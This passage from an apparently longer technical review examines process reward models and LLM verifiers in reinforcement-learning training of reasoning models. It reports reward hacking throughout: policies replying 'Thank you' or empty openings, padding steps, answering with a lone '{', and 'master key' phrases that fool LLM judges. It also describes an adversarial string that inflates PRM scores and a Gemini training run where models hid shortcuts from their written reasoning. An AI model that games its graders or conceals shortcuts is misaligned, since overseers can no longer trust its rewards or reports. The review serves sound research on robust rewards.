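The fixes prevented the collapse, but the PRM then contributed little. Across six models, adding the PRM with both fixes changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the answer reward alone.

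### Crediting only the worst step

Adding up step scores can cause trouble even when the PRM recognises the errors. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used PRM800K to train a PRM that gives wrong steps negative scores. The table shows the scores it gave a nine-step response with a wrong answer. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. Each return covers that step and all later ones.

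| Step | PRM score | Return using the sum | Return using a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
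| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, every planning step has a positive return and every solution step has a negative one. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and the policy learned to write plans without solutions.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If w is the step with the lowest score, then

return from step t = lowest score in the response if t ≤ w, otherwise 0

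Steps up to the worst one share the blame for it, while later steps get neither credit nor blame. Padding no longer pays, because extra steps cannot raise a minimum. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then adds the results up as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−score of step i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(−score ÷ T) over all steps

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. The table uses T = 1, while the training runs used 0.1. Every return in the last column is negative, and the lowest is at step 5, where the first error occurs.

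When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with sums, training collapsed at step 25, while training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best checkpoint from the minimum run did about as well as one trained on answer checks alone, and the run reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in only about 30% as many steps.

But at step 270 the true reward fell sharply while the PRM reward rose. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads left to right, so it scores such a reply without information about whether a solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only PRM rewards, and concluded that hacking was inevitable without some other signal.

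Their remedy was to check the final answers on a tenth of the problems, about 800. Training then remained stable, and the average over five benchmarks reached 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for answer checks on every problem. About nine-tenths of this gain came from one benchmark, the AMC23 competition, so the evidence for better reasoning in general is weak.

An answer check can also fail to prevent a collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the check at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. The PRM did not penalise the repetition either, which they attribute to the lack of such text in its training data.

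### Elaborate errors and empty openings

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using one of two public PRMs as the only reward.

One team trained a policy against a frozen Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the probability of success after each step, and used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed below 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

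Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detects the first wrong step, so the team used the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like "Thank you" in the earlier runs, this sentence contains no mathematical claim that could be wrong.

To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the team reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics.

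| Solutions | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The policy still solved almost nothing, so the other 57% may come from incorrect mathematics that the PRM scores highly rather than from better reasoning.

The 43% is also a rough figure. The comparison did not include reworded solutions from the untrained policy, so part of the drop could occur when any solution is reworded. In an earlier test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered Skywork scores by only 0.02 on average, but that test used the 7-billion-parameter version of the PRM.

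Before training any policy, Tiwari and colleagues had also attacked the PRMs directly by searching for a 100-token string that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the smaller Skywork PRM, they found one that raised the mean score from 0.24 to 0.95 and also worked on new problems. The larger Skywork PRM was much more resistant to the attack, and the search failed on the Qwen PRM.

Yet the policy took fewer than 100 training steps to exploit the Qwen PRM completely. This is probably because the attack left the flawed reasoning steps in place, where they still determined the minimum step score, while the policy could stop writing them. A PRM that withstands one kind of attack may therefore still be easy to exploit in training.

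These runs were a harsh test because the policy was small and could solve hardly any of the problems, so there were few correct solutions for a good PRM to reinforce. An outcome reward would also have given the empty opening no credit. The results therefore don't show that a stronger policy would fail in the same way on problems it can sometimes solve.

### Is this staleness, or were the PRMs wrong from the start?

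A frozen PRM gives the same text the same score throughout training. "Thank you" would have scored just as well before training as it did at step 270. Gao, Xu and colleagues confirmed that their PRM had such a flaw without training a policy. They added meaningless steps to correct solutions, or repeated a step in the middle, and found that the padded versions received higher rewards than the originals.

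The Qwen PRM had a similar weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues gave it only the solution, without the question, its scores fell by just 0.07 on average. A PRM whose scores depend so little on the question is poorly suited to detecting responses that don't answer it.

A reward can become stale because of flaws it had from the start. The Skywork PRM's reward began at about 0.1, when the policy solved almost nothing, so on average it was close to correct. By the end of training, the policy had learned to exploit the PRM's existing flaws, and the reward was above 0.8 though accuracy had barely changed.

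A change in the value of the steps can't explain this. The Skywork PRM predicts success, and the policy still fails on at least 96% of problems, so its steps have not become much more valuable. The repetition in Cheng and colleagues' run is the clearest candidate for an error on unfamiliar text, though they did not compare the PRM's accuracy on repetitive and ordinary responses.

Separating these causes requires trusted labels for the policy's own outputs at several checkpoints, including the first. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates on such outputs at the start and end of training. More detailed measurements could distinguish four cases:

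| Explanation | What the measurements would show |
|---|---|
| The PRM was never accurate for this policy | A high error rate on the policy's first outputs |
| Old mistakes became more common | Steady error rates for each kind of response (empty, padded, ordinary), but a changing mix of kinds |
| The text became unfamiliar | A rising error rate on ordinary attempts at the same problems |
| The target moved | For a fixed set of steps, a new success rate under the current policy but the same PRM score |

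None of the experiments above made all these measurements, but Gupta and Joshi cite one project, PRIME, in which a frozen PRM became less accurate as training went on.

Training the same policy against two different PRMs is another way to separate the policy's contribution from the PRM's. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two PRMs with the same architecture on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from human labels, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigned to possible positions of the first error.

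The two PRMs were almost equally good at choosing the best of eight solutions, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1% over three benchmarks. But when the team used each as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PURE, the run with the supervised PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 steps. The run with the unsupervised PRM finished without any sign of hacking and reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% for answer checks.

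Both runs started from the same policy, so the difference must come from the PRMs, and the selection test did not predict it. The result also contradicts the claim that hacking is inevitable with PRM rewards alone, at least in runs of this length. But when the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, the policy eventually exploited both PRMs, so the unsupervised PRM is not safe in general. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why one was more robust than the other.

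### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

An answer check gives GRPO no learning signal when all the rollouts for a problem fail. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a frozen PRM only in that case. If some of a problem's eight rollouts are right and others wrong, the answer check alone determines the update.

When VeriGate uses the PRM, it credits each step with that step's score and all later ones. It then applies GRPO's advantage formula to these credits, using the mean and standard deviation over all steps in all eight rollouts.

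The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH for 900 steps, with and without the gate. For comparison, they used the PRM as an outcome reward by multiplying its step scores together.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of PRM scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, gated | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Step credit, no gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
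| Step credit, gated (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The gate prevented the collapse with either form of PRM reward. The gains over the answer check were small except on AMC, which accounted for about 70% of the improvement across six benchmarks. A version of GRPO that used no PRM and did not divide by the standard deviation scored higher on MATH-500, at 44.4%.

A 7-billion-parameter policy did not collapse even when the product of PRM scores was its only reward. It scored 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 92.3% with answer checks. Its greater ability may have protected it, but its training also differed. The larger policy could write longer responses, and the team updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

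Agrawal, Liu and Huang argue that their normalised advantages make the PRM harder to exploit. If a habit adds the same amount to the credit of every step in the group, or multiplies all the credits by the same positive number, the advantages stay the same. But normalisation doesn't protect against a habit that only some of the rollouts have. Suppose every step scores 0.5. The first step of a three-step response then has a credit of 1.5, while the first step of a ten-step response has 5. The policy can still gain credit by padding its responses with extra steps, as Gao, Xu and colleagues' policy did, and the gate only limits how often this happens.

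How much it limits this depends on the problems. Before training, all eight of the small policy's rollouts failed on 46% of the MATH problems and on 83% of a harder set, DAPO-MATH. The PRM would therefore supply the reward for most DAPO-MATH problems. Its scores were also much worse at separating right from wrong solutions on DAPO-MATH than on MATH-500.

The team tested this situation by training only on 2,969 MATH problems that the small policy had failed to solve after one pass of ordinary GRPO. With the product of PRM scores as the reward, the PRM's score rose quickly while the true reward stayed near zero. They then scored the responses with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd:

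| Training method | Qwen PRM (used in training) | Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first policy had adapted to the peculiarities of the Qwen PRM. Its wrong but high-scoring responses also tended to be longer and have more steps. Even so, the policy reached 64.5% on GSM8K after training on these problems with the product of PRM scores, compared with 49.4% after training with answer checks alone. A flawed PRM can be more useful than a correct answer check that almost never gives a reward.

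### A more accurate PRM helps, but not enough

Developers could also repair the PRM before freezing it. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, who traced PRMs' leniency to unbalanced training data, developed a method called PRISM. Ordinary training pushes each step's score towards its label separately. PRISM compares a right and a wrong continuation of the same partial solution, and minimises

loss = −log σ(score of right step − score of wrong step)

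where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher, and shrinks as the right step pulls ahead.

PRM800K supplied only about 26,000 good pairs, so the team created more by treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step. Such a step looks relevant and may be true, but it comes too early. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. A PRM trained this way may penalise a policy that learns to skip steps, which capable models increasingly do.

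On PRMBench, PRISM cut the Qwen PRM's false positive rate from 69% to 47%, but raised its false negative rate from 4% to 13%. When each PRM was used as the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2% with the original PRM and 42.5% with PRISM. The gain on MATH-500 was smaller, from 14.2% to 15.8%.

The results for the original PRM are identical to those in *VeriGate* on all six benchmarks, so they probably come from the same run. If so, the improved PRM recovered only about a quarter of the 40 points that the policy lost on GSM8K when it was trained on PRM scores instead of answer checks. The gate recovered nearly all of them with the original PRM.

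### Scoring the reasoning can change what a model discloses

Checking answers can't reveal every problem that comes from rewarding written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

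This was not a test of a PRM, but a PRM also rewards and penalises the text of the reasoning. If it gives low scores to steps that admit a guess or a shortcut, the policy can raise its reward by leaving out the admission and keeping the shortcut. An answer check would not detect this if the final answer was right.

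## Does updating a process reward model during the run keep it accurate?

A developer could retrain the PRM on the policy's latest responses, so that a new exploit such as an empty reply would soon appear in the PRM's training data with a low label. But a conventional PRM needs a label on every step, and people cannot mark thousands of new solutions between updates. Estimating the labels from continuations takes about ten times as many rollouts as sampling the responses alone, according to *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

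Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured a similar overhead. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and rewarded each segment by the change in success rate from its start to its end. The continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, the version with segment rewards made 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO.

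### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get step scores from right-or-wrong labels on whole responses, which an answer checker already supplies. Their implicit PRM consists of two language models that start out identical. One serves as a reference, and training adjusts the other. The reward for a response compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

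reward of response = β × log(trained model's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the reward splits exactly into one term per token:

reward of token = β × log(trained model's probability for the token ÷ reference model's probability for it)

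Training needs only a label l for the whole response, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It minimises

loss = −l × log σ(reward of response) − (1 − l) × log(1 − σ(reward of response))

where σ is the logistic function. This pushes the trained model to give right responses more probability than the reference model does, and wrong responses less.

Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the reference model gives the next token a probability of 0.30 and the trained model gives it 0.60, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2, or +0.035. If the two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10 instead, the reward is 0.05 × log 0.25, or −0.069.

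The sum of the token rewards up to some point also has a meaning. Take a partial solution and let the reference model continue it in every possible way. For each finished response, exp(reward ÷ β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities. When these ratios are averaged over the reference model's continuations, its probabilities for the continuations cancel. The trained model's probabilities for them remain, and these sum to 1. Only the ratio for the partial solution is left, so

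sum of token rewards so far = β × log(average of exp(reward of finished response ÷ β))

The right-hand side is a kind of average of the final rewards that gives more weight to the high ones. It lies between the plain mean, which resembles a soft Monte Carlo label, and the maximum, which resembles a hard label.

This identity is exact, but it concerns the PRM's own reward for the finished response rather than whether the answer is correct. If the PRM scores whole responses wrongly, its values for partial solutions are wrong too. The average is also taken over the reference model's continuations, so with a fixed reference the values reflect how well the starting policy would finish the solution, not how well the current policy would.

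Yuan and colleagues found that their implicit PRM was better at selecting among finished solutions than a PRM built with Math-Shepherd's method, while using less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further gain.

### How PRIME updates the PRM and the policy together

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, trains an implicit PRM during the run. The policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each step then goes as follows:

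1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems.
2. A rule grades them. A maths answer gets 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, while a program gets the share of tests it passes.
3. A filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
4. The PRM and the reference model compute a reward for every token.
5. The PRM trains on these responses, with the rule's grades as labels.
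6. The policy trains on the grades and the token rewards combined.

For the grades, the advantage is a response's reward minus the average of the other three. If one response in four is right, it gets +1 and the others get −0.33. For the token rewards, PRIME subtracts the other responses' average reward per token from each token's reward, then adds up the results from that token to the end of the response. A token with an average reward therefore adds nothing, which removes some of the incentive to pad responses. The policy update uses the sum of the two advantages.

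The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on 230,000 example solutions. The comparison run used the same algorithm with the rule's grades alone.

| Training | Steps | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 0 | 3.3% | 66.2% | 17.8% | 28.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 20.0% | 73.2% | 26.7% | 36.9% |
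| PRIME | 240 | 20.0% | 78.2% | 27.5% | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 26.7% | 79.2% | 28.6% | 43.9% |

PRIME reached the comparison run's final training reward in 40% of the steps, hence the claim that it is 2.5 times as sample-efficient. Each step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 in the other run, mostly because of the PRM update, so PRIME cut the time needed to reach that reward by about half. With three other training algorithms, PRIME raised the average score by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

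Such a speed-up can come partly from a baseline that learns too slowly. Singh and colleagues tested a different method, which chooses better training problems, and found that ordinary GRPO came within half a point of it when they doubled GRPO's initial learning rate. Cui and colleagues don't report a similar check for PRIME.

### The frozen PRM declined and the online ones improved

To test whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues ran PRIME with three PRMs. One started from the fine-tuned model and trained online, as usual. The second, EurusPRM, had extra training on 500,000 examples generated by Llama and Qwen models before the run, and stayed frozen during it. The third was EurusPRM with online updates. Throughout each run, the team measured how accurately the PRM told right from wrong responses in pairs drawn from the current policy.

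The frozen PRM's accuracy started high and fell gradually over roughly 240 steps, while the accuracy of both online PRMs rose. The frozen PRM's decline is the most direct published evidence that a PRM goes stale during reasoning training, because it was measured on one PRM as one policy's outputs changed. The fairest comparison is between the frozen and online versions of EurusPRM, which started with the same weights. The other online PRM started from the fine-tuned model with no reward training, so it had no initial accuracy to lose.

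Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to distribution shift, meaning that the policy's text moved away from the PRM's training data. But the policy was also training to raise the PRM's scores, so it could have learned to produce more of the text that the PRM already misjudged. Their measurements can't distinguish between these explanations. Harder problems passing the filter probably don't fully explain the decline, because the same filter applied to the online PRMs, which improved.

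The measured accuracy applies only to whole responses. No one labelled the individual steps, so an online PRM could get better at recognising responses with correct answers while still giving credit to the wrong steps.

A PRM that started from the policy's own fine-tuned checkpoint led to higher training rewards and test accuracy than EurusPRM, which had extra training beforehand, even when EurusPRM was updated online. Cui and colleagues suggest that the shared starting point reduces the mismatch between PRM and policy, because such a PRM learns only from the policy's own responses. Using a larger PRM didn't help much. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRMs with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

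Using a PRM that is one update behind seems harmless. PRIME normally scores each batch before the PRM trains on it. Scoring the batch again afterwards made the PRM more accurate but left the policy's training reward about the same.

### The PRM is only as current as its labels

An online PRM keeps up with the policy because a rule labels every new batch. The labels take almost no extra compute, since the policy update needs the same grades. However, the PRM also learns the rule's mistakes. Suppose a maths checker accepts any list of candidate answers that includes the right one. Once the policy starts writing such lists, the PRM will learn that they succeed and begin to reward the tokens that introduce them. An online PRM could therefore spread an exploit faster than the checker would alone.

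Cui and colleagues describe exact matching as an "unhackable" reward. That is roughly fair for false positives in mathematics, but simple checkers also reject many correct answers, and a PRM updated on their labels would learn to penalise the tokens that lead to those answers. The accuracy curve would not reveal this, because it measures agreement with the checker.

Singh and colleagues found that a lenient checker led their policies to stop boxing their answers over time. By default, the checker graded the boxed answer, or the last number in the response if there was no box. A checker that accepted only boxed answers prevented this without lowering accuracy. A PRM trained on the lenient checker's verdicts would not have learned to penalize unboxed answers.

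Cui and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for PRIME's speed. They regard its token rewards as potential-based shaping, which adds the change in an estimate of progress to each step's reward. This speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, but the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the estimate has the same value at the end of every response. In PRIME the final value is the PRM's score for the response, so an inaccurate PRM can change which policy gets the most reward.

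### Trained on whole responses, used on parts

Gao, Chen and colleagues object that an implicit PRM learns from whole responses but has to score unfinished ones. The training loss constrains only the total reward for a response. To predict a 90% chance that a 1,000-token response is right, the PRM must give it a total reward of about 2.2. It can reach this total by making every token 4.5% more probable than the reference model does, or by making 63 tokens twice as probable and leaving the rest unchanged. Both fit the label equally well, and the 63 tokens could be formatting that happens to correlate with right answers.

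Their alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the two language models but trains on every prefix of a response, meaning the text from its start up to a given token. For each prefix, training raises the average token reward if the full response ends correctly and lowers it if it doesn't. As with other value labels, a prefix that contains an error can be labeled positive if the policy later recovers.

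On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, IPVRM raised the average F1 score (which combines success on faulty and faultless solutions) from 25.4 to 39.1 with Qwen3-0.6B and from 42.2 to 45.6 with Qwen3-8B. Both models gained much less at picking the best of several finished solutions, 3.0 points for the small model and 0.1 for the large one. This fits the objection, because an ordinary implicit PRM learns to select whole responses.

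Even with IPVRM, the credit assigned to a single token remained unreliable. The team cut solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens, and let the policy finish each one. The value of the prefix predicted success moderately well, ranking a successful branch above a failed one 64% of the time. The change in value from the last token had almost no correlation with success (0.02). A weak correlation was likely because each branch had only one continuation, but the result is still little evidence that these rewards identify the decisive token.

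The team then trained policies with each reward. The last column adds DistRL, a method that also updates likely tokens the policy did not sample. The figures are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO, answer check only | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
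| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

PRIME beat the answer check by less than a point on the Qwen models and did slightly worse than it on the Llama models, where most of the gaps are small enough to be noise. This only weakly replicates the 4.1-point advantage that Cui and colleagues reported at 240 steps, though the models and training set-ups differ.

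### Updating can also ruin the PRM

Updating a PRM during training doesn't always keep it accurate. When Gao, Chen and colleagues updated IPVRM on Llama-3.2-1B's responses without precautions, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than one trained with a frozen PRM.

They attribute this to unbalanced labels. When the policy solves a problem most of the time, nearly all of the new labels are positive, and the PRM can fit them by scoring everything highly. On a hard problem it can do the reverse. They made two corrections:

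- They gave the rarer outcome more weight. If three responses out of four are right, each right one counts 0.25 and the wrong one 0.75, so both sides have equal weight in total.
- They added the problem's success rate to the PRM's prediction as a baseline, so that the PRM has to learn only what distinguishes one response from another.

Either correction stabilised training, and using both worked best. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two together raised the policy's average from 15.4% to 16.7%. PRIME's difficulty filter serves partly the same purpose because, as Cui and colleagues note, it balances the PRM's data. But a filter can leave an imbalance within each problem. Gao, Chen and colleagues also trained only on problems with both right and wrong responses, and their PRM still failed without the corrections.

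The reference model can also go out of date. Gao, Chen and colleagues used the latest policy as the reference instead of the fixed starting model, which raised the average from 15.2% to 16.7% on Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8% to 4.8% on Llama-3.2-1B. Cui and colleagues had tried the same change in PRIME and found little difference in training reward.

An implicit PRM may be especially likely to lose accuracy if it is frozen. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work in which token-level implicit rewards fit their training data as well as explicit PRMs do but often generalise poorly. If so, regular updates would matter more for implicit PRMs than for other kinds.

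### Other ways to keep step rewards current

Some methods take their examples of good reasoning from an expert instead of relying mainly on a checker. In Wu, Zhu and colleagues' *rePIRL* (2026), the PRM learns to score an expert's solutions above the policy's own, and the PRM and the policy take turns updating. Training also averages the token rewards over each response instead of summing them, to discourage hacking. With Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, the method did better than earlier PRMs on seven maths and coding benchmarks. But while the policy's solutions stay up to date, the expert's don't, so they can't teach the PRM to value good methods that the policy finds and the expert never used.

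*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that act over several turns. At each round, the PRM learns to distinguish expert demonstrations from the outputs of every policy so far. Keeping the older outputs should prevent the PRM from forgetting an exploit that an earlier policy used.

PRIME is also poorly suited to some agent tasks because it needs outcomes that are simply right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this requirement by training an implicit PRM on pairs of attempts, one better than the other. It uses the previous policy as the reference model, so the reference changes during the run.

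Singh and colleagues used no learned PRM and instead estimated step values from the current policy's continuations. These values cannot go stale, because they are estimated again at every update. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reward scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But it scored 14.3 points lower when both methods generated the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points lower when both had the same computing time. With one continuation instead of four at each point where a solution was cut, these deficits shrank to 6.8 and 2.2 points. Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with VinePPO, another method based on continuations, over 96 steps on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The two reached similar accuracy, but PRIME took 1.2 hours and VinePPO took 13.9.

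Singh and colleagues also showed that a reward can damage the policy even when it is up to date. When they gave the continuation-based reward a large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Throughout the run, the part of the update specific to step rewards still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means identical directions), so the reward had not gone stale. But the policy had moved much further from its starting point than in runs with a small weight, and its outputs had become more random, which the team considers consistent with overoptimisation.

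Ordinary GRPO may already supply some step-level credit. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO is equivalent to training with a PRM whose scores are Monte Carlo estimates from the current rollouts. If three of eight responses begin with the same step and two of those three reach the correct answer, that step has an estimated value of 2/3. GRPO therefore has no separate PRM to update, although the estimates are crude when few responses share a step.

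A developer can also stop using the PRM before the policy learns to exploit it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose process reward kept rising after update 30 while its outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The final score was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, so the process reward added little. The developers chose the schedule after seeing when the first run failed, and another task might need a different one.

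### The longest tested runs

The longest published run with an online PRM appears to be Cui and colleagues' 800-step run, which updated the policy's weights 3,200 times. Test accuracy kept improving, and their method, PRIME, finished 3.7% ahead of training on outcomes alone. They tracked the PRM's own accuracy in shorter runs of up to about 350 steps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run was 13 times as long as the 800-step run.

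PRIME has been tested once on a model that already wrote long chains of thought, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In 330 steps, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 52.0%. Updating the PRM added only about 18% to the training time, because most of that time was spent generating the long responses. Cui and colleagues reported the policy's scores for this run but not the PRM's accuracy, so it remains unknown whether online updates keep a PRM accurate on long chains that backtrack.

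## Do language-model verifiers degrade as the policy trains against them?

An online PRM needs a right-or-wrong label for every new response. When rules cannot supply one, developers often use a generative verifier. In several training runs, policies learned to make a frozen verifier accept wrong answers or responses with no answer. Other verifiers stayed accurate for the several hundred steps over which researchers tested them.

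### Judging with and without a reference answer

A reference-based verifier receives the correct answer along with the policy's response and only has to decide whether the two match. Like a rule-based answer matcher, it can ignore the reasoning. A reference-free verifier receives only the problem and the response, so it has to work out whether the answer is right.

Zhou and colleagues found that reference-free verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the response with their own answer. On hard problems that answer was often wrong, and 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifiers in this work rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. More capable verifiers helped, but their accuracy on hard maths problems levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

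Verifiers caught fewer wrong responses when a stronger model had written them, while problem difficulty had no consistent effect. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong maths solutions but only 17% of a strong model's. Nearly all of the 15 verifiers showed the same pattern in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its Youden's J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17, and the learning signal would lose three quarters of its strength. Replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o made the least difference with strong generators, because both verifiers caught fewer of those generators' errors.

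The decline during training could be smaller than in this comparison of finished models, since few runs improve a policy by as much as the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. It could also be larger, because training reinforces the wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

### A more accurate verifier that the policy learned to fool

Huang and colleagues used reference-based verifiers only to recheck answers that Math-Verify had rejected. For the gain in mathematics described earlier, the verifier was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned for verification.

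To make this model a better judge, the team then sampled its judgments on solutions to 1,000 problems, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of them. On a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had rejected, precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

The improved verifier did worse in reinforcement learning. On the DeepScaleR problems, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's oracle rewards for about 450 steps. The training reward then rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply, and training collapsed. The two rewards also diverged on two other datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the trained policies. The first two rows cover six maths benchmarks, and the last covers GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table also includes general-verifier, which another team fine-tuned.

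| Training data | Math-Verify only | With general-verifier | With Huang and colleagues' verifier | Step at which its reward left the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | about 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | about 200 |

The maths figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show the later collapse on DeepScaleR. On science, the policy ended slightly below its starting score of 36.4.

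In most of the exploits, the policy answered with either a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy's whole answer was "{". The verifier's written reasoning treated the brace as the set {0.3}, then described a set with one element as equivalent to that element.

Combining the verifier with a strict rule-based checker, Math-Verify, did not protect against this. A response earns the reward if either checker accepts it, so Math-Verify cannot block a response that the language model wrongly accepts. The fixed test also gave little warning, because most acceptances came from Math-Verify, which kept the combined system's average precision at 0.98.

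Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of nonsense answer, without training a policy. The untrained verifier accepted these 12.3% of the time and the fine-tuned one 18.8% of the time. But the fine-tuned verifier accepted random characters, which the policy went on to exploit, less often than the untrained one did (10.6% compared with 20.8%). The team suggests that their policy was too weak to exploit the untrained verifier's faults.

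### Responses with no answer in them

A policy can also earn rewards without attempting the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B made one pass over 30,000 questions, or about 230 batches. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, with access to the reference answers. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, its entire response was "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the rest were similar opening phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

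Zhao and colleagues call such responses master keys. They tested ten of them on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The keys included a blank space, a colon, and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst key and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
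| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
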